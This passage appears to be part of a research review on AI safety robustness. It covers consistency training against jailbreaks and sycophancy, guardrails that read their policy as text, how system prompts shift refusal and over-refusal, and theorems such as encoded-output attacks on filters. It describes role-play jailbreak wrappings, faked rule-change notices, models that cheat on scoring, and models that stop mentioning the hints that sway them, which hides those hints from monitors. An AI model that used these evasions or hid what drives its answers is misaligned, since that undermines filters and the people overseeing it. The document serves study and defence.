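BCT's success against jailbreaks also seems to depend on the setup. Irpan and colleagues used it on Gemma 3 27B and cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used the same model with different training data and a lighter form of fine-tuning, and the attack success rate went from 49% to 51%.

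### Deciding which changes are irrelevant

None of the formulas above contains a label for right or wrong, but each needs pairs of prompts that should get the same response, and somebody has to choose those pairs. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses this choice as two relations, *R* and *S*. Whenever *R* holds between two prompts, *S* must hold between their responses. For sycophancy, *R* might hold between two prompts that ask the same question but state different opinions, and *S* between two responses that give the same answer.

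They anticipate the objection that this only moves the difficulty from specifying good behavior to specifying *R* and *S*. They reply that specifying *R* and *S* is often easier, since seeing that two answers conflict takes less skill than writing a good one. This seems right for many alterations. Hardly anyone thinks that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 should depend on what the user believes it to be, and a developer can rule this out without calculating the divisor.

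It is less clear for the alterations in jailbreaks. In one of Han and colleagues' test cases, the clean prompt is a request for a phishing script that tricks people into giving away personal information, and the wrapped prompt is a request for a film scene of a scammer calling a victim. The model trained with BCT wrote the scene, while the one trained with the new method refused and suggested a more positive film. Han and colleagues count the scene as a failure and the refusal as a success. But AILuminate's rules allow a character in a story to urge an accomplice to rob a bank. Under those rules, a scene without usable instructions might well be acceptable, and the refusal would then be a mistake.

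Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give an example in which a user with a small emergency fund asks whether to leave it in a savings account. The wrapped version of the question adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns, and training teaches the model to answer as if the user had not said so. This made sense in their experiment because they had deliberately trained the model to give reckless financial advice and wanted to see whether consistency training would stop this. But a human adviser who ignored a client's attitude to risk would be doing the job badly.

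The choice of *S* also matters, because somebody has to decide which part of the response should stay the same. BCT trains the model to match the whole text of the clean response, which never mentions a hint because the clean prompt has none. But when a user's hint changes a model's answer, the model sometimes mentions the hint in its reasoning, which helps anyone who monitors it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that models mentioned hints much less often after BCT, even on questions where a hint still changed their answer.

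Their alternative matches only how often the model shows one chosen behavior. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer in 40% of its attempts with the hint and 5% without it. If *p* is the first rate, *p*<sub>ref</sub> the second, and *T* is 1 for an attempt that picks the hinted answer and 0 for any other, each attempt with the hint earns the reward

*r* = −(*p* − *p*<sub>ref</sub>)(*T* − *p*).

An attempt that picks the hinted answer gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other attempt gets +0.14, so training pushes the rate down toward 5%. The rest of the response can vary, and the models kept mentioning the hints in most of the tests. The drawback is that the specification becomes more visible, because somebody has to write the classifier *T* and choose the reference prompts.

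### The filter and the clean response

After choosing the pairs, a developer still needs good responses to the clean prompts for the model to copy. Irpan and colleagues concede that their methods assume the model behaves well on clean prompts, and that if it doesn't, training could make it consistently unsafe. They guarded against this by filtering out prompts the model had not refused. They add that people must still guide the choice of clean prompts and wrappings, and design the filters.

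The filter checks whether the model refused a request, not whether it should have. The two checks give the same result only because every request came from HarmBench's list of harmful behaviors, which draws on the use policies of four companies. Suppose the list had included a harmless question about how to kill a stuck computer program, and the model refused it because of the word "kill". If the model answered a role-play version of the question, the pair would pass the filter, and training would teach the model to refuse the role-play version too.

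Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the clean responses are bad by fine-tuning open models to misbehave in particular ways and then applying consistency training. In models trained to be sycophantic, ACT raised sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10 points on average, but results varied so much between runs that this could be chance. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models, since ordinary models are usually not sycophantic on clean prompts and these often were.

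However, consistency training sometimes changed the behavior a model started with. In models trained to cheat on tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring, ACT cut the cheating by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that cheating took many forms and was easily disturbed, while sycophancy was a single stable habit. If they are right, consistency training may change a model's policy even when the developer didn't intend it to.

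Training on clean responses can also change behavior the developer didn't mean to change. Gautam and colleagues studied a Gemma model that produced increasingly distressed text when users repeatedly rejected its answers. They trained it with BCT to respond as calmly as it would without the rejections. This worked, but attack success on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. They attribute the rise to the model learning to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which suits a frustrated user with a math puzzle but not someone who keeps pressing for dangerous instructions. They conclude that training against one problem can make another worse when the two "require opposite policies".

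Some versions put the specification into the clean prompt. Han and colleagues also wanted models to volunteer safety warnings, so they gave the frozen copy a system prompt containing the relevant fact. In one example, the fact was that children under 24 months should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and the model in training saw only a parent's request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The developers wrote the rule down, and "consistency" means behaving as if the rule were in the prompt when it isn't. They also told the copy, in the system prompt, to answer the question and not to refuse, but the response they present as good begins by declining to recommend the recipe.

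In *Self-CTRL* (2026), the model itself states a rule for when it would refuse a kind of request, and the researchers check the rule against prompts on either side of the stated boundary. In one example, the model should refuse to explain how to find someone's Social Security number but answer a question about the penalties for identity theft. This check can reveal a gap between what a model says it will do and what it does. But the stated rule comes from the model's earlier training, so behavior that matches it doesn't show that the developer would approve of the rule.

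### Does fresh data prevent outdated rules?

Irpan and colleagues argue that consistency training makes it easier to change a model's rules. Suppose a developer has collected thousands of refusals of requests for explicit fiction and then decides to allow such fiction. Reusing those refusals would train the next model on the old rule, a problem the researchers call *specification staleness*. With consistency training, the developer generates new responses from the current model each time. The researchers therefore think a developer who changes the rules does not have to update the jailbreak dataset to match.

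The argument works if the model has already learned the new rule. The model will then answer a clean request for explicit fiction, the filter will drop that request because the model no longer refuses it, and training will not change the new permission. This reduces the developer's work, because they have to teach the new rule only on clean requests.

But rewriting the guidelines doesn't change the model's weights, so if nobody has retrained the model on the new rule, its fresh responses will still follow the old one. It will refuse the plain request for explicit fiction, and any wrapped version that it answers will pass the filter. Consistency training would then teach it to refuse more of what the developer now wants to allow.

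If the developer makes the rules stricter, the list of harmful requests may lack examples of what is now forbidden, such as requests for detailed advice on evading a workplace drug test. The filter can only remove requests, so somebody has to notice the gap and write new ones, even if the model already refuses them when asked plainly.

The experiments don't settle this, because Irpan and colleagues never change the rules between collecting the data and training. They say the method solves specification staleness "by design", but they tested *capability staleness*, the harm from training a model on answers by an older and weaker one. The results were mixed. For sycophancy, the old answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and training on them cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a broad knowledge test from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT. The researchers say these answers were also out of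 line with current priorities, so the comparison can't separate the two kinds of staleness. For jailbreaks, the old answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is much closer to the model being trained. As the table above shows, training on them stopped fewer attacks than BCT did but left the model more willing to answer harmless requests.

### When a stated purpose should change the answer

Relevant context is hardest to separate from wrapping when the user gives a reason for asking. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) includes an experiment with 24 requests that could serve good or bad ends, such as how to get into a locked iPhone. In the harmless version, the user has forgotten the passcode to their own phone, while in the harmful one they want to read the messages on an ex's phone. A small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, refused 33% of the requests with a harmless purpose, 62%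 with no stated purpose and 71% with a harmful one. So the model took some account of the purpose, which the experiment's design treats as correct.

Suppose a developer includes "it's my own phone and I forgot the passcode" among the wrappings for consistency training, with the bare request as the clean prompt. The model refused 15 of the 24 bare requests but only 8 when the same requests included a harmless purpose. At least seven requests therefore pass Irpan and colleagues' filter, because the model refused the clean version and answered the wrapped one. BCT would count these as successful jailbreaks and train the model to refuse the owners' requests.

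For a phone manufacturer's support bot, this could be the right result. The company may want its staff to handle every locked phone, since they can ask for proof of purchase and the bot can't. A thief would also claim to own the phone, so under this policy the user's explanation is only wrapping. A general-purpose assistant might instead take people at their word when the likely harm is small. Under that policy, the explanation is the most important part of the prompt, and the trained refusal is an over-refusal. Both developers would have the same prompts, recorded refusals and loss, so neither could tell from a low loss whether training had made the model better or worse.

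The same is true of claimed professions. A user who claims to be a nurse and asks about dangerous drug combinations may be entitled to a fuller answer in a hospital's own system, where staff log in, than in an anonymous public chat. Ignoring a stated purpose can also make a model less cautious. If a model normally answers the question about the phone when it comes without context, training it to disregard added context would teach it to help the user who has mentioned the ex's messages.

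Ideally, training would teach a model to ignore only the context that should not matter. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested something close to this with four methods, including BCT and ACT, on two small models. They used multiple-choice questions with hints such as "I believe the answer is B". To questions the models got wrong without a hint, they added a hint that named either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Training reduced the influence of both kinds of hint by about the same amount. Gupta and colleagues point out that ignoring the hint altogether is the best way to satisfy all four training objectives. When they changed BCT's target answers to depend on whether the hint was correct, the training mostly just became less effective.

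The models hadn't learned a general rule about ignoring hints either. All the training hints came before the question. In one comparison of hints that had been about equally persuasive, ACT removed 82% of the harmful influence when the hint came before the answer options and only 17% when it came after them. Unlike these hints, a stated purpose can be real evidence about what the user needs, so a larger model might learn to handle it better. But the training objective wouldn't encourage that if the developer had labeled the purpose as wrapping.

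Pres and colleagues do allow for relations under which the response should change. In their scheme for serving groups of users with different values, people in the same group get equivalent responses. Where two groups' principles conflict, a response has to satisfy those of the user's own group and not the other group's. A developer could treat owners and snoopers as two such groups, so that the user's purpose affects the answer as it should. But the formula contains a term *C*<sub>*g*</sub>, the principles of group *g*, and the developer has to write those principles and decide whether to believe a user who claims to belong to the group.

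## What happens to a trained system when the rules change

Companies do rewrite their principles, as Anthropic did in January 2026 when it published a new constitution for its Claude models. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, describes it as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with some absolute bans, such as on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic uses the text directly in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses. According to *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), the document covers only the company's mainline, general-access models, and some models it builds for specialized uses don't fully fit it. Anthropic therefore already works with more than one specification.

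On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the guidance now follows five underlying values, among them faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. The revision also adjusts some default behaviors and drops much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The practical change may be modest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, where a specification is most needed.

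Some rules also differ from one user to the next. OpenAI's Daybreak program lets vetted customers use its models for cybersecurity work that the models would often refuse to do for others. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* explains that customers are vetted because the same abilities help people defend networks and attack them. Under the terms of November 2026, the program has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue members get "reduced refusals" from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but a third model, Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for everyone below Red. Members may ask only about systems that they own or have permission to test. Developers using OpenAI's API turn the access on with a setting in each request. A refusal can therefore be correct for one user and an over-refusal for another who sends the same words to the same model on the same day.

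OpenAI will probably revise the Model Spec again. In an edition from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and both the law and public opinion change.

OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters report cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026). Replacing the policy text should be enough to update a guardrail model that reads it at run time, but a chat model such as Beam has no such text to replace because its refusals are in its weights.

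### Deleting a single rule

Older guardrail models had a fixed list of hazards. Meta's Llama Guard has 14 categories, and a customer can exempt one but has to retrain the model to restructure the list, as Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. Newer ones, such as DynaGuard, receive a policy in ordinary language along with the conversation they check, so a bank and a school could use the same guardrail with different policies. If this works, such a guardrail is target-agnostic in the sense that it works for any specification its users can write down.

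Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether these models apply the policy they receive. They took conversations that violated a rule on the list and deleted only the violated rule or rules, which changed the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". For the school with the homework helper, this would mean deleting the ban on finished answers and rechecking a chat in which the model had given a pupil the answer *x* = 7. A guardrail that still blocked the chat would be enforcing a rule the school no longer had.

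Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases. When set to write out its reasoning before answering, it switched in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a larger model trained for this job, switched in only 36%.

Li and colleagues also removed the entire list of rules. All three models then labeled nearly everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real violations with the share of real violations that the model flags.) So DynaGuard's output does depend on whether it is given rules, but too little on which rules they are.

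In another test, the researchers kept all the rules but changed their order, which should make no difference. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B's accuracy in reasoning mode stayed at about 77%. DynaGuard made both kinds of error that Tramèr and colleagues described for digits. It often kept its verdict when the right verdict had changed, and it sometimes changed its verdict when it should have kept it.

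Li and colleagues conclude that specialized training has weakened the model's ability to reason about a policy. The comparison can't establish this, because the models differ in size as well as in training. A high switching rate is also harder to interpret when a model catches few violations, since a guardrail that never flagged anything would give the right verdict after every deletion. Qwen3-4B without reasoning had an F1 score of 26.9% under the full policy. Qwen3-4B with reasoning is a fairer comparison, because its F1 was 55.1%, close to DynaGuard's 56.6%. It still adapted to the deletion more than twice as often as DynaGuard.

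The paper's own guardrail, LPG, has to output the number of each rule it classifies as violated. Li and colleagues trained it on about 40,000 records and designed the data so that no two examples would contain the same list of policies, which keeps it from memorizing their order or wording. LPG had the highest average accuracy among the policy-reading guardrails they compared, at 84.5%. However, the deletion experiment covers only the three existing models, so it doesn't show whether LPG would drop a verdict once the rule behind it was deleted.

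### The same picture under different policies

Deleting a rule tests only a change from forbidden to allowed. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a larger test that uses images to check changes in both directions. Its 2,000 cases use only 265 images, each paired with seven or eight different sets of rules on average. All but three of the images are allowed under some sets and forbidden under others.

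The rules come from 28 policies in seven categories, such as nudity, violence and privacy. A policy for medical education might allow nudity in a medical image, while a strict family policy would forbid all nudity. Each set of rules contains one policy from each category and forbids an image if any of the seven policies forbids it.

To label the images, three models recorded simple facts about each one, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting. All three agreed on 97.5% of these facts, and a majority vote settled the rest. A program then applied each policy to the facts. If the right verdict on an image changes from one policy to another, a reader can therefore trace the change to a particular difference between them.

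Song and colleagues mainly use a paired score. For each image and category, they pair every case in which the image is forbidden with every case in which it is allowed. A guardrail gets credit for a pair only if it judges both cases correctly. The score is the share of pairs it gets right, averaged over the images and categories.

Suppose two policies forbid a photograph and three allow it. Matching each policy that forbids it with each that allows it makes six pairs, and a guardrail gets a pair right if it is right under both policies. A guardrail that always blocks the photograph is right under two of the five policies but gets none of the pairs right. One that blocks it under both policies that forbid it and one that allows it is right under four of the five policies and gets four of the six pairs right.

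The table gives the paired score over the whole benchmark, then the accuracy on each half. One half uses the kinds of policies Song and colleagues trained their own models on, and the other uses policies they held out.

| Model | Paired score | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.6 | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 3.2 | 52.1% | 52.3% |
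| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 66.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6 | 70.1% | 78.3% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 64.8 | 86.6% | 61.1% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 72.1 | 86.3% | 69.9% |

Flipping a coin for each verdict would get about a quarter of the pairs right, if only the verdicts counted. Llama Guard 4 scores far below this because it tends to give an image the same verdict whatever the policy. A guardrail that always did so would score zero, yet it would count as perfectly robust to a change of policy under the prediction-change definition, where an attack succeeds only if it changes the response.

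An ordinary F1 score can fail to show that a model doesn't adapt when the policy changes. GuardReasoner-VL-3B has an F1 of 59.2, slightly above GPT-5.4's 57.8, but its paired score is 3.2, compared with 45.5 for GPT-5.4. GuardReasoner-VL-3B often recognizes risky content but seldom revises its verdict when the policy allows that content.

PolicyShiftGuard-7B has the best paired score by a wide margin, and it still leads on the held-out policies, scoring 70.4 to Gemini 3 Flash's 55.9. But its accuracy falls by more than 16 points on those policies, where Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, is right more often. The smaller PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy falls by more than 25 points. Some of what these models learned evidently applies only to the policies they were trained on.

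Much of the gain comes from training on matched pairs. Let *q*<sup>+</sup> be a prompt with an image and a policy that forbids it, *q*<sup>−</sup> the same image with a policy that allows it, and *s* the model's score for the verdict "unsafe". One term in the training is

*L*<sub>pair</sub> = max(0, *m* − [*s*(*q*<sup>+</sup>) − *s*(*q*<sup>−</sup>)]).

The term is zero once the forbidding policy scores at least *m* higher than the allowing one. This is close to the opposite of consistency training, which pulls the responses to two prompts together. Here the developer knows the difference between the prompts matters and pushes the verdicts apart. Without this term, the larger model's average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, even though it trained on the same additional examples.

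Reasoning also helped general-purpose models, as it had in the deletion test. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's paired score rose from 18.6 to 29.8 when it reasoned first, but the time per decision rose from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. That is too slow for a filter that has to check every upload.

Piao and colleagues use more extreme policies in their benchmark, SafeEditBench. None of the images is unsafe under the most permissive of its five policies, while 59% are unsafe under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss. One policy allows sexually suggestive pictures. The researchers chose odd rules because a guardrail that relies on common sense will misapply them. They report that models trained on one policy did far worse under others and sometimes lost the ability to follow basic instructions.

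Song and colleagues tested seven existing models on SafeEditBench. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an ordinary image-and-text model, scored highest, at 48.7, while the six specialized guardrails scored between 27.5 and 45.6. This agrees with the results for DynaGuard and suggests that training a model to enforce one set of rules can make it worse at enforcing a different set.

Li et al. and Song et al. each propose the method that wins their own comparison, so their results call for caution. Piao et al. also designed their guardrail, SafeGuard-VL, to adapt to new policies and report that it does, but one version got a paired score of only 4.0 on PolicyShiftBench. PolicyShiftGuard-7B has done well on at least one outside test, SafeEditBench, where it scored 61.7, well above the others. All of these image tests use explicit, mostly English policy texts and still pictures, and none includes an attacker.

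### When the refusals are in the weights

A chat model can also receive new rules as text in its system prompt. But it has already learned what to refuse during training, so both that training and the new rules affect what it refuses.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Introspective Coupling* while trying to train Qwen3-8B to explain when its refusals depended on the system prompt. They wrote prompts that described the user in different ways, such as an assistant at a children's after-school homework program, which might call for more caution, or a certified sex education teacher. The system prompt so rarely turned an answer into a refusal that the model never learned to predict when it would. The researchers attribute this to alignment training, which they say makes refusals "highly stable across system prompts".

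This stability is useful when someone lies about being a teacher, but it is a problem for an operator with a legitimate reason to want different behavior. The finding is limited because the prompts described a user and did not state a new policy. A model that does not adjust to a description of the user may still follow an explicit rule.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sent the same requests to 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, some of which stressed answering, refusing or asking for clarification. They separated how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones from how willing it is to refuse in general, which a refusal rate combines.

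The separation comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests it refuses. If *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d*′ means the model distinguishes the two groups better. A lower *c* means it refuses more readily, whether or not it should.

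System prompts mostly changed *c*, which averaged 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing. All 13 models shifted in this direction. The effect on *d*′ was less consistent. The average *d*′ was 2.46 with prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 with prompts that stressed evidence, but most other differences between kinds of prompt were not statistically significant, and their direction varied by model. For a model with a *d*′ of 2.4, lowering *c* from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Clearer instructions also made the models more willing to refuse without reliably improving their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. The choice of model had a far larger effect than the choice of prompt.

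These results qualify the claim that refusals rarely change with the system prompt, since they show moderate changes in a predictable direction. But a revised specification usually requires a more selective change than making the model more or less willing overall. If a developer decides to allow explicit fiction and forbid advice on cheating a workplace drug test, the model has to refuse less in one area and more in the other. A prompt that makes it more cautious everywhere would also make it refuse more of the fiction.

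The experiment doesn't show how well a model would follow such a revision, because the labels "safe" and "unsafe" came from existing benchmarks and stayed fixed. One could repeat it with labels from the new rulebook. In a category where the rules had been reversed, a model that still followed the old rules would have a *d*′ below zero. The evidence is also limited for the strongest systems. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten open-weight models on 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 each.

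Refusals for other reasons are easier to influence. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, asked three small models questions that the accompanying picture could not answer. Instructing the models to refuse when the picture lacked evidence, or simply to refuse questions that should not be answered, raised refusals by 18 to 45 percentage points. An instruction about harmful requests changed the refusal rate by −2 to +13 points. All the questions were harmless, so this instruction should have had no effect, and the larger increases are over-refusals it caused.

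*Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) examines whether a chat model can be given a new set of safety rules, or "safety config", at run time. The simplest method it tests is to put the config and five handwritten examples into the prompt. This was not enough for complex rules. A standard chat model was too restrictive to be helpful, and a version with less training did not follow the config. The paper concludes that models need training to follow such configs. It tested models from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

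OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5-Mini supports the idea that training can help. After practice with rules about kiwis and PINs, the model followed a safety policy in its system prompt much more closely. That policy made the model stricter, which is the easier direction to test. A developer who wants to relax a rule has to undo refusals learned in earlier training.

Daybreak shows that a company can relax at least some rules for one group without relaxing them for everyone. OpenAI distinguishes safety systems that block or reroute a request from refusals by the model itself, and approved members may still encounter both. A company can switch off a separate filter for certain accounts without changing the model. To reduce the model's own refusals, it needs either a model that responds to some signal of who is asking or a second model trained differently. OpenAI uses the second approach for some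 Red members, who can apply for access to specialized models such as GPT-6 Cyber.

### Attacking a system before and after the switch

All these experiments change the policy and check the system's ordinary verdicts or refusals. None measures how well the system resists jailbreaks under the old rules and then again under the new ones, which would show whether robustness carries over. Researchers could run this test with existing methods.

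It needs two rulebooks that differ in both directions. The old one might forbid explicit fiction and allow detailed advice on cheating a workplace drug test, and the new one might do the reverse. Both would forbid help with nerve agents and allow questions about the history of chemical warfare. The experiment could then go like this:

1. Teach the old rules to two copies of a model with plain requests only. Give one copy additional adversarial training under the old rules.
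2. Measure attack success on the forbidden requests and over-refusal on the allowed ones.
3. Switch both copies to the new rules in the same way, either with a new system prompt or with a short round of fine-tuning on plain requests. Leave out jailbreaks.
4. Search for new attacks against each copy, and score the results under the new rules.
5. For comparison, train a third copy with plain requests and adversarial training under the new rules from the beginning.

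The attacks in the fourth step have to be new, because the purple experiment showed that a defense can stop nearly all the attacks used to train it and still fail against new ones.

The requests about drug tests would be the most informative, since the model had no reason to defend against them before the switch. Let *a*<sub>plain</sub> be the attack success rate on these requests for the copy without adversarial training, *a*<sub>old</sub> the rate for the copy with adversarial training under the old rules, and *a*<sub>new</sub> the rate for the third copy. The share of robustness that carried over is

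(*a*<sub>plain</sub> − *a*<sub>old</sub>) / (*a*<sub>plain</sub> − *a*<sub>new</sub>).

If the rates were 80%, 50% and 20%, the share would be 30/60, or one half. A share near one would mean that the model had learned to recognize what a disguised request was asking for, whatever the topic, and the developer could change the rules with little additional training. A share near zero would mean that it had learned to recognize particular forbidden topics, and the developer would have to repeat the adversarial training after every revision. For a fair comparison, all three copies must also refuse the plain requests about drug tests equally often. Otherwise the share would partly measure how well each copy had learned the new rule.

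The explicit fiction would test for the opposite problem, over-refusal. The new rules allow such stories, but adversarial training under the old rules taught the model to refuse requests for them wrapped in role-play. If the copy with adversarial training refuses these prompts more often than the other copy does, its earlier robustness now causes over-refusals. The plain request might not show this, because the switch to the new rules would have taught the model to answer it.

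The requests about nerve agents test whether the switch damaged protection that should have stayed the same. Such damage could easily happen, since Gautam and colleagues found that training a model to stay calm made it much easier to jailbreak, although nobody had meant to change its refusals.

The same design works for a guardrail that reads its policy as text, where switching policies means replacing the text. The guardrail might apply the new policy well to ordinary conversations but still miss disguised violations. Li and colleagues trained LPG partly on public jailbreak and safety data and tested it on HarmBench, but they did not compare its resistance to attacks under two conflicting policies.

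Researchers should also let the attacker fake a rule change. The more readily a system adopts new policies, the more an attacker gains by faking one, such as a notice that explicit fiction is now permitted. A model whose refusals hardly respond to text is safer against this trick but harder to update, so developers who want both flexibility and security need a way to tell real changes from fake ones. OpenAI handles this outside the conversation. An individual who wants Daybreak access must verify their identity and register a physical security key, and organizations go through a separate approval process. A user can't get the reduced refusals just by telling the model that they are a security professional, but someone who took over an approved account might.

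## Which parts of robustness research carry over to a new specification

Nobody can say how much of a model's robustness survives a change of rules until someone runs this experiment. But besides training models, robustness researchers prove theorems, study how models refuse, and develop training recipes and ways to test defenses. Some of this work depends much less on the rules than a trained model does.

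### Theorems that hold for any rule

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if training makes an unwanted behavior rare without removing it entirely, some prompt will bring it back. They start with a function *B* that scores any text from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behavior, such as politeness. They then treat the model's output *P*, before anyone has typed a prompt, as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

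*P* = *α* *P*<sub>−</sub> + (1 − *α*) *P*<sub>+</sub>.

Here *α* is the weight of the badly behaved source. Training may make it tiny, but the theorem requires only that it stay above zero. The theorem also assumes that, after any prompt, the badly behaved source has an average score no higher than some negative number *γ*. Finally, the two sources must be easy enough to tell apart. For sentences drawn from the badly behaved source, the logarithm of the ratio of that source's probability of writing the sentence to the other source's must average more than some positive number *β*.

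The proof uses a prompt made of sentences typical of the badly behaved source. A language model continues the text it has read, so each sentence makes it more likely to go on as that source would. By Bayes' rule, after *n* such sentences the odds in favor of the badly behaved source are roughly

*α* / (1 − *α*) × *e*<sup>*βn*</sup>,

which becomes large however small *α* was. To bring the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*, it is enough to write

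(1/*β*) (log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

sentences. Suppose *α* is about two in a billion, so that log(1/*α*) is 20, and let *β* be 10 and *ε* be 0.01. The formula gives 2.6, so three sentences would do. These values of *α* and *β* are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. The estimates are rough, because nobody can extract the two sources from a real model and the researchers had to use separately trained models in their place.

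The proof does not depend on what *B* measures. In the experiments, *B* measured agreeableness in one case and opposition to immigration in another. If someone who preferred rude chatbots reversed the sign of the politeness score, the theorem would show, under the same assumptions, that a user can talk a rude model into being polite.

This makes the theorem true for every specification of this kind, but stating it requires one. Without *B*, neither source is the badly behaved one, and *α* has no meaning. The attacker's prompt also depends on *B*, so the attacker usually has to write a new one when the specification changes. For example, sentences that make a model disagreeable will not usually make it reveal a password.

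The theorem does not cover behavior that training has removed completely. It also assumes each text is scored by itself, so it doesn't directly apply to rules that depend on context, such as the homework helper's.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, studied filters instead. They distinguish rules about form, such as a ban on certain words, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for committing crimes. They argue that if a rule about meaning forbids a text, it should also forbid any encoded version that the reader can decode.

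They then prove that no such rule can permit some texts and forbid others if users may have codes that the filter lacks. Suppose the homework helper's filter forbids "x = 7" and permits "Keep practicing!" A pupil tells the model to use a code in which "Keep practicing!" stands for "x = 7". The reply now gives away the answer, but the filter can't distinguish it from ordinary encouragement, so it would have to block the phrase every time. Since a code can pair any permitted text with a forbidden one, the filter would have to block everything or let everything through.

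The proof assumes that the model can apply any code a user describes. The code also depends on which texts the filter permits. A real user may not know this, so Glukhov and colleagues describe a version of the attack that uses encryption. A developer could respond by blocking anything that looks encrypted, but that rule would restrict the form of a text rather than its content.

The theorem does not apply to rules about form. If a developer bans only the word "purple", an encrypted "purple" does not break the rule. The theorem also does not apply to a filter that allows only answers from an approved list, though such a filter would make the chatbot much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues point out that even these filters can fail to keep information from a determined user, who may ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them.

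For filters that check computer programs, Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem. By this theorem, if a rule permits some program behaviors and forbids others, no procedure can decide for every program whether it follows the rule. Suppose such a checker existed and the rule permitted doing nothing. Someone could take any program *Q* and write a new program that runs *Q* to the end and then does something forbidden. The new program would break the rule if and only if *Q* stopped, so the checker would reveal whether *Q* stops, and Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

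A third result concerns defenses that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, let *f*(*x*) be the harm that results from prompt *x* and *τ* the threshold above which it counts as unsafe. They prove that a defense can't have all of these properties:

- It treats similar prompts similarly (continuity).
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
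- It brings the harm of every prompt below *τ*.

A series of prompts can shade gradually from a safe request into an unsafe one. The defense leaves each safe prompt in the series unchanged. Because it can't make sudden jumps, it must also leave unchanged the prompt where the harm first reaches *τ*, and that prompt gets through. The argument works for any continuous *f* and any *τ*, as long as some prompts are safe and others unsafe. That condition failed for one of the three models that Bhatt and colleagues tested, which had no unsafe region, though a stricter threshold might have produced one.

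The trilemma's practical consequences are more limited than its name suggests. A prompt exactly at the threshold is a borderline case that hardly differs from the safe prompts next to it. To prove that some clearly unsafe prompts must get through as well, Bhatt and colleagues have to assume that harm rises steeply enough near that point. They list many defenses that the theorem does not cover, including safety training, output filters and simple blocklists. They also give a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a defense that makes every prompt safe must turn two different prompts into the same one. This seems harmless, since such a defense is meant to turn forbidden requests into allowed ones.

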